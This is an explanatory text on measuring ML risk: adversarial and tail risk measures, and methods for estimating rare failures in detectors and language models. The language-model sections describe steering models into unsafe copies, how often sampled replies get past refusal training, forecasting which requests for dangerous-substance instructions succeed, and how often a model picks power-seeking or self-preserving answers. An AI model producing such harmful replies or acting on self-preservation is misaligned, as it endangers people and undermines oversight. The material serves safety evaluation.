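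Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In a second example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and a success would kill a million people. The defenders can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, he chooses B. If he can find out in advance whether B would work, he chooses B with a probability of 60% and otherwise tries A. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone. The same numbers give the expected deaths for every combination:

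| Defence | Attacker does no research | Attacker researches B | Attacker researches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation: listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defenders know, then choosing the defence with the lowest maximum expected loss across them. In the table, that defence is moderate protection against both plans. If the attacker does no research, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best defence.

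They also write that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then gives up 28% of the time. This leads to the fewest attacks but not the fewest deaths. Without any defence, he succeeds 72% of the time if he researches both plans and 60% if he researches neither.

Records of past attacks can also mislead when trained and untrained attackers favour different types of attack. In another of their invented examples, trained attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A attacks and 91% with type B, while untrained attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Trained attackers carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks but only 11 of the 1,011 type B attacks, so 46% of all type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, which makes type A look like the weak point. A defence that pushes both groups from A to B would roughly double their success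 rates.

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, for attacks as much as for natural hazards. This view of probability is defensible, since a company can always state how likely it thinks an attack is. But the company needs that estimate to choose a defence, and its choice can change how likely an attack is.

Game theory deals with this by modelling the attacker's choice. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the robot company could switch to a hardened detector that misses people in 0.60% of ordinary frames but in only 20% of attacked ones. If attackers alter 0.1% of frames whichever detector is used, the old detector has the lower risk, 0.45% compared with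 0.62%. If they would alter 5% of frames when 80% of attacks succeed, but still 0.1% when 20% succeed, the old detector's risk is 4.35% and the hardened one's is still 0.62%.

Adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian method related to game theory, also allows for uncertainty about what the attacker wants and knows. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and adds up the probabilities of the cases that lead to an attack. These assumptions may be as uncertain as the attack share itself, so it can be easier to work out what share would change the decision. The hardened detector has the lower risk if attackers alter more than about 0.4% of frames, and the company may be able to judge whether that is plausible without an exact estimate.

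### Attacks that succeed unnoticed

The 80% success rate also needs an estimate. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, take the attack as given and define the probability of damage as

$$P_{\text{dam}} = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{success}).$$

One example is a filter that blocks copyrighted pictures. An attacker may alter a picture so that the filter lets it through, but a human moderator may still notice the alteration.

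Testing with random perturbations would underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose one in a million allowed perturbations fools the filter on a given picture. A thousand random draws have only a 0.1% chance of including one, but a capable attacker uses an algorithm to search for them. The test therefore has to simulate an attacker with realistic tools, computing power and access to the model.

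Having people inspect every successful perturbation for every new model would take too long. Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that the chance of going unnoticed depends only on the perturbation's size. A team can then estimate this relation, Ψ, once for each application. For each model, it finds the smallest successful perturbation of each of n pictures, with size dᵢ, and calculates

$$\hat P_{\text{dam}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\text{success}} \Psi(d_i).$$

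They compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 200 pictures, three of them trained to resist attacks:

| Classifier | Attack success, size up to 2/255 | Attack success, size up to 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

Engstrom-Robust is better than Rice-Overfit at the smaller limit on perturbation size and worse at the larger one. A curve giving the chance that a perturbation of each size goes unnoticed removes the need to choose a limit, but the study had no human inspectors from whom to estimate it. The study instead set this chance equal to the share of all picture-and-model pairs that need a larger perturbation to cause an error.

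If every picture has some successful perturbation, this substitute for a real detection curve always makes the compared models' scores average about one half. Here they average 0.49. Four fragile classifiers would get the same average as four very robust ones, so the scores can rank models but are not absolute probabilities of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach claim no more than this ranking for the substitute. A real detection curve would turn the scores into such probabilities, but the company would still have to multiply them by the share of inputs that attackers alter.

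### Equal averages, different tails

Even without attacks, an average can hide rare, large losses. Suppose detectors C and D both cause an average loss of 10 a day. C causes a loss of 10 every day, while D causes a loss of 5 on 99 days out of 100 and a loss of 505 on the remaining day.

A quantile describes how high the loss gets outside a chosen tail. For a tail share t, it is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most t. Finance calls it value-at-risk. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share t of cases:

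$$\mathrm{CVaR}_t(L) = \min_u \left( u + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-u,\,0)]}{t} \right).$$

The quantile is one value of u that gives the minimum. For the two detectors and a tail of 5%, the measures are:

| Detector | Average | Quantile | CVaR | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 105 | 505 |

The quantile makes D look better, because D's disasters are rarer than 5% and the quantile ignores their size. CVaR includes them.

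CVaR is also the highest average loss possible if no case becomes more than 1/t times as common, so it is useful when the operational profile is uncertain. In the dry town, with miss rates of 0.2% in clear weather, 1% in rain and 10% in fog, the CVaR over kinds of weather for the worst 5% of frames is 2.8%. That is the miss rate in a place with 20% fog and 80% rain. Losses must first be averaged within each kind of weather. If the company used the 0-or-1 loss of each frame instead, the worst 5% would include every miss, and CVaR would be 7.4%, which is just the ordinary risk multiplied by 20.

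Worst-subgroup risk is the highest average loss in any group on a stated list:

$$\rho_{\text{group}}(f) = \max_g \mathbb{E}[L \mid g].$$

Suppose a detector misses 6% of wheelchair users and 1% of everyone else, and wheelchair users make up 2% of the people it should detect. It misses 1.1% of people on average, but its worst-subgroup risk is 6%. A detector that misses 1.2% of every group has a slightly worse average but a much lower worst-subgroup risk.

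The measure cannot reveal a problem in a group that nobody listed, and long lists of small groups produce false alarms. If a detector misses 1% of people in each of 20 groups and the company tests 100 people per group, there is an 81% chance that at least one group has an observed miss rate of 3% or more. The company should therefore retest the worst group on new data before drawing conclusions.

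### From random noise to the worst perturbation

The same choice of summary arises inside the inner average, over the perturbations of a single picture. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, replace that average with

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\right)^{1/q}.$$

When q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, high losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the value approaches the worst case.

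Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a quantile instead. With a 0-or-1 loss, this gives the version of probabilistic robustness that has a tolerance. They train with CVaR because it is an upper bound on the quantile that is easier to minimise. If random noise causes an error on a picture with probability p, the measures give these values:

| Measure | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
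|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Quantile, tolerance 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rice and colleagues, q = 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A value of 0.50 for a picture that fails once in a thousand draws is hard to interpret. Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to a model's robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. A tolerance of 5% is easier to interpret.

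The choice of q can change which of two networks has the lower loss. Rice and colleagues measured the loss under uniform noise of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially. At q = 1, the ordinarily trained network had a loss of 0.45 and the adversarially trained one had a loss of 0.73. At q = 10 the losses were 0.84 and 0.73, and at q = 1,000 they were 4.99 and 0.80.

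Plain Monte Carlo sampling gave only 1.22 instead of 4.99, because few random draws hit the rare perturbations that dominate at high q. Rice and colleagues instead draw perturbations with probability proportional to their ordinary probability times the loss raised to a power, which they increase gradually from 0 to q. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the resulting losses. Plain sampling came much closer for small rotations, crops, flips and changes of scale, which have only a few parameters, giving 3.87 compared with 4.89.

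Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows the share of pictures that each network classified correctly:

| Training | No noise | Random noise | At least 99% of perturbations | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Their method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

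Their method had the best result under random noise and for the 99% criterion. The network withstood at least 99% of perturbations for 88.55% of pictures, but the attack found a harmful perturbation for nearly every picture.

Their theory helps explain this. For two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, requiring a classifier to withstand all but a fixed share of perturbations lowers its accuracy by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The loss does not shrink towards zero if the classifier must withstand every perturbation. Random noise barely moves a picture towards the decision boundary, so a classifier can meet the weaker requirement almost without changing, and it remains about as easy to attack as before.

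### When to use the average, the tail or the worst case

Of these measures, only the average can be multiplied by the number of uses to give the expected total harm. If the loss function already accounts for how bad each outcome is, CVaR counts severity a second time. A city that would suffer the same total harm from detectors C and D over ten years has no reason to prefer C, unless a loss of 505 in one day is worse than a loss of 5 on each of 101 days. If it is worse, the city can assign a higher loss to that day and keep using the average. The average is suitable for choosing between detectors for a large fleet when the profile is well known and attacks are rare.

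Tail measures are useful because people seldom have a loss function good enough for the average loss to be sufficient. A small company may not survive D's bad day, however small the losses on the other 99. The people who bear the losses may also differ from those who benefit, and in an average, slightly better service for most pedestrians can offset dangerous service for wheelchair users. CVaR is therefore a reasonable basis for setting financial reserves and for deciding whether the robot may move to a town with uncertain weather. Worst-subgroup risk is suited to deciding whether the service is safe enough for everyone who will encounter it.

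Adversarial risk is the right measure when an attacker can search for a long time and reuse what works. If one altered picture passes the copyright filter, people can upload it thousands of times, even if a random alteration would have failed. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) objects that an adversary who searches every possible perturbation may be unnaturally strong, especially in high dimensions. Rice and colleagues note that the worst case is meaningless for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size.

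Preparing a model for the worst case can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points. That loss may be acceptable for a filter under constant attack, but if a delivery robot meets a hostile pedestrian once a year, the extra errors on ordinary days would probably do more harm than the attacks.

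## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Some failures that occur without an attacker are still too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a delivery robot fails to stop in one encounter in a million, a test of 10,000 encounters will have no failures 99% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero. In the other 1% of tests, the estimate will be at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but no single test of this size can produce one close to the true rate.

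### The cost of plain sampling

For a failure probability p and n independent draws, the standard error relative to p is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The product np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Showing only that the rate is below some limit is cheaper, because of the 3/n bound for tests without a failure:

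| Failure probability | Draws for a relative error of 10% | Draws without a failure to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

A robot that has 60,000 encounters a year would take about 1,700 years to reach 100 million. At 1,000 pictures a second, a small image classifier can process 100 million simulated pictures in about a day, but few models and simulators are that fast.

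Even a small probability of failure matters when a model is used heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harmful reply with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

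In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can establish the reliability required of flight-control software by testing it. The usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n bound, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it meets this limit, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

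Adding a backup program does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. If two programs each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But showing that their failures are independent at that level takes just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at first and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another u hours without failing is

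$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda u}\; t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+u}.$$

After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours is only 50%. Raising that chance to 99% would require 990,000 failure-free hours of testing. A tester can justify more confidence from the same test only by starting with more confidence, for example because the design is very simple. For a failure limit of one in a billion, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that starting belief.

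Less strict limits are feasible to test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that standards for systems that act only when called on, such as a nuclear plant's protection system, use the probability of failure on demand. A team can simulate enough realistic demands to check a limit of one failure in 10,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

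The argument is strongest for a decision made before release. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in less than two years, but this would expose the public to the risk being measured. The company would also change the software during that time and have to decide which of the earlier miles still count. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury are enough to make the same claim about injuries. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate assumes that automated cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, which is doubtful because they make different mistakes.

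### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and corrects for this afterwards, using the same reweighting identity that adapts a sample from one town to another:

1. Choose a second distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are common.
2. Draw inputs from q and run the model on them.
3. Multiply each loss by the input's importance weight, p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution in use.
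4. Average the results.

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is with a child in dark clothes in dense fog, and the robot fails to stop in 10% of these. Such failures then occur in one encounter in a million. The company draws half of its simulated encounters from this situation and half from ordinary use, so each encounter with a child in fog has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 draws, about 1,000 are encounters with a child in fog and 100 of those end in failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million draws to reach the same error.

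Suppose the robot also fails in 10% of encounters where low sun reflects off a wet street, a condition nobody at the company has thought of. Such encounters make up 4 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is 5 in a million. Only one test in 250 would include such a failure among its 2,000 draws. In the other 249, the company would estimate a failure rate of about one in a million, with a reported error of 10%, when the true rate is five times that.

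The estimator is still unbiased, because in the one remaining test the reflection failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. Developers who got that result might well dismiss it as a fluke. Checking that the weights average 1, a common way to look for errors, would not help either, because they average 1 whether or not the sample contains a reflection. It is safest to read such an estimate as the risk from the failures the proposal was designed to find.

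In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues used this approach. They trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations, weighted the results to correct for the change in frequency, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. They also tested a real car on a track, with simulated vehicles around it. The weights depend on a model of how people normally drive, so the crash rate will be wrong if that model has the wrong frequency for, say, sudden lane changes.

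### An unsafe copy of a language model

For language models, developers can use a proposal that makes harmful replies more common without changing the question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behavior is missed by testing only one reply per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When it chose the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

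They then built unsafe versions of each model by activation steering, which changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations as it wrote. To keep the unsafe version similar to the original, they could mix the two models' word probabilities or switch to the original after the first few words. A reply's weight is the probability that the original model writes it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version, including any mixing or switching, writes it.

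Most estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, and a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 14% for a rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies more often, but no feasible number of samples could confirm an estimate of 5 in a trillion.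 Estimates this small could be too low, because the unsafe copy may never have written the kind of harmful reply that the original model would occasionally give.

The sensitivity to wording also makes even an accurate estimate for one request less informative about deployment, where people phrase the same request in many ways. A second language model classified which replies were harmful, so both the weighted and the ordinary estimates omit any kind of harm that this model fails to detect.

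### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching the last level means failure:

$$\mathbb{P}(s \ge L_K) = \mathbb{P}(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \mathbb{P}(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

For a robot's detector, the score can be how far its confidence that a person is present has fallen. The detector stops reporting a person when this confidence drops below the earlier cut-off of about 2%. The method then works as follows:

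1. Draw 1,000 random noise patterns for a picture of a person and run the detector on each.
2. Record the share of patterns that reach the next level, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 patterns again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that takes it back below the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the noise distribution.
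5. Repeat from the second step until the patterns reach the last level, then multiply the shares.

A run might give these results:

| Confidence falls below | Share of patterns that get there from the previous level | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 12% |
| 70% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.096% |
| 25% | 15% | 0.0144% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.00101% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.000101% |

The estimated miss rate is about one in a million. If the patterns at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 24%, and 5,600 patterns per level would reduce it to 10%. With 20 small steps per copy, that many patterns takes about 570,000 runs of the detector, whereas plain sampling would need 100 million to reach the same 10% error. If copies of the same survivor take too few steps, they stay similar and the real error is larger.

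This approach depends on failures having warning signs. Suppose one noise pattern in 100,000 contains a dead sensor patch that completely covers the person, but the detector's confidence stays near 99% when the patch is anywhere else. In 99% of runs, none of the 1,000 starting patterns contains such a patch, and small changes to a pattern of rain will not create one. The samples all move towards the failures caused by rain, and the estimate is one in a million instead of the true figure of 11 in a million. Repeating the run would usually give about the same answer, which makes the wrong figure look reliable.

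Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951. Wang and colleagues credit Webb and colleagues with first using splitting to estimate the probability that random noise makes an image classifier fail. Their method needed only the classifier's outputs and changed the noisy images by random steps. Tit and colleagues later developed more efficient estimators that also use information from inside the network.

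Text is harder to change in small steps, because replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole sentence. Liu and colleagues instead split replies while the language model is still generating them. At set points, they group the unfinished replies by the model's internal activations, which can indicate early whether a reply will be harmful. They then give each group about the same number of copies and divide the group's total weight equally among its copies.

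For example, suppose 1,000 unfinished replies start with a weight of 0.001 each, and 10 of them seem likely to become harmful. Those 10 have a total weight of 0.01. Copying expands this suspicious group to 500 replies with a weight of 0.00002 each, and the other 990 are reduced to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. If five replies in the suspicious group end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

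Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, but a poor grouping makes it unreliable. One harmful reply from the group that seemed harmless would add 0.00198 to the estimate, about 20 times the amount from the suspicious group. If the activations contained no useful information, the variance in this example would be roughly twice that of plain sampling with 1,000 replies.

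The original model writes every word, which is an advantage over using an unsafe copy. If the company later changes its definition of a harmful reply, it can rescore the stored replies with the same weights. A proposal built for the old definition might almost never produce replies that count as harmful under the new one.

### Extending the tail of observed scores

A developer can also forecast failures that no test has produced by studying how close the worst test inputs came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for queries to a language model:

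1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

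The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a high value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. In terms of probabilities, this means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability p of 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and dividing once more gives a probability of about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

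Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities without sampling billions of replies. For models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

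| | Tail extrapolation | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. A minority of very poor forecasts contributed much of it, since 72% were within a factor of ten. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The bell curve did worse because most queries are far from succeeding, and their scores contain little information about the most dangerous queries.

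In a smaller experiment, the team sampled actual replies and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time. The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different instructions. For questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Most of the advantage over the bell curve therefore disappeared in the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

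The method assumes that the most dangerous queries in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the test. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including it. If the test misses it, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the example would still be 1.7%, but there is an 86% chance that those queries would include the trick, making the real maximum 100%. The fit would not reveal the error, because all ten points it uses would come from ordinary queries.

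Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries and suggest monitoring the highest probabilities during deployment. Replaying past conversations with users would give more natural queries, but these may still not include tricks that people invent later.

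A simpler forecast uses the observed distribution of failure probabilities without extrapolating beyond it. If a share F of queries have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. Angell and colleagues tested this method on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, and their forecasts from 30% of the rewordings were close to the results for the other 70%. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests, which made the test easier than forecasting for requests on new subjects.

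### A comparison with known probabilities

Comparing these methods requires failures whose true probability is known, because the error each method reports for itself cannot be trusted. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, obtained such probabilities by running each of three very small language models on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. The models had one, two and four layers and always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The inputs were strings of random tokens from distributions such as Python code or Spanish text. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton selected up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

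Both importance sampling methods use gradients to estimate how the target token's score would change if an input token changed. One method considers each position separately and raises the probability of tokens that are likely to increase the score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that increase the score only in combination.

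Two other methods extrapolate from the model's activations and token scores without finding any input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target.

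Converting the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report into factors gives the typical ratio between the estimate and the truth:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

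Fitting a normal distribution, probably the first method an engineer would try, is barely better than a constant guess. Changing each token position separately works worse in the larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more. Recombining activations becomes more accurate with more samples, but its error levels off above that of importance sampling. The remaining error therefore comes from treating the two parts of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

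These figures make all the methods look better than they are. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. A developer who needs an estimate doesn't have those true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raise this objection and compare the methods without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

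On the same benchmark, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the activations, which, unlike text, can change smoothly. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

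The best method depended on how heavily underestimates counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination won because it mostly overestimated. That bias may be acceptable when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but it would waste effort when choosing which of many harmless faults to repair.

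Splitting also severely underestimated some probabilities, most visibly for strings of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, which gave too little probability to extreme values. Drawing more samples from that distribution would not correct them. Splitting could also overestimate probabilities, since some activations that the sampler reaches may not correspond to any actual text.

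Even the reference values are uncertain for very small probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference probability has a relative error of 48%. That is small compared with the errors of the methods, but it grows as the probability falls, so brute-force sampling soon becomes too imprecise to check them.

Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, which can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the output as random still gives the probability of each output. For this reason, they continue to study extrapolation, although it has so far given worse results than importance sampling.

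*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a framework published in 2026, describes the field as still at an early stage. The benchmark covers single tokens from models with at most four layers, whereas a harmful plan by a current system can take thousands of tokens and several exchanges with a user. No study has compared importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation on failures of that kind with known probabilities, and estimating those probabilities by brute force would take far too much computation.

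## Whether simulated image corruptions predict real conditions

A miss rate measured in artificial fog is only useful if the detector fails about as often in real fog. Artificial fog is a synthetic corruption, meaning a computed imitation of a real disturbance. Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce, because researchers can turn one clear, correctly labeled photograph into any number of foggy ones with the same label. Studies that compare synthetic corruptions with real pictures have reported correlations between 0.24 and 0.92.

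### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which alters the ImageNet validation pictures in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, as from bit errors.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
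- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, so every picture has 75 altered versions. Some corruptions also vary at random. For example, the fog algorithm draws a new cloud for each picture.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions drawn with approximately their real-world frequency. With a loss of 0 or 1, one minus this quantity is a deployment risk. Their score, however, contains no frequencies. For a model f and a corruption c, they add up the error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

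$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The final score is the plain average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's score of 76.7% is relative to AlexNet's errors and is not an error rate. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions unequal weights. If AlexNet misclassified 50% of brightened pictures and 90% of noisy ones, an extra percentage point of error on brightened pictures would raise the score 1.8 times as much as one on noisy pictures.

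The corruptions and their severities were not chosen from a sample of any deployment. The average gives fog the same weight as frosted glass, which a delivery robot rarely looks through, and it excludes clean images. Each image also gets only one main corruption, whereas rain at dusk makes an image dark, noisy and blurred at once. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) cites uncertainty about how often corruptions occur in practice as a reason to preserve accuracy on clean images while improving robustness.

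The mix of severities matters as much as the mix of corruptions. Suppose a detector misses 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of people at five severities of fog, from lightest to heaviest. The plain average is 6.2%. In a town where those severities make up 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the fog, the miss rate is 2.2%. In a harbour where the shares are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, it is 9.1%.

Some researchers leave out the strongest level of corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) does so because corruption at that level often hides the object. That is reasonable in a study of recognition, but an estimate of a robot's deployment risk has to include fog thick enough to hide objects if the robot will drive in it.

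### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

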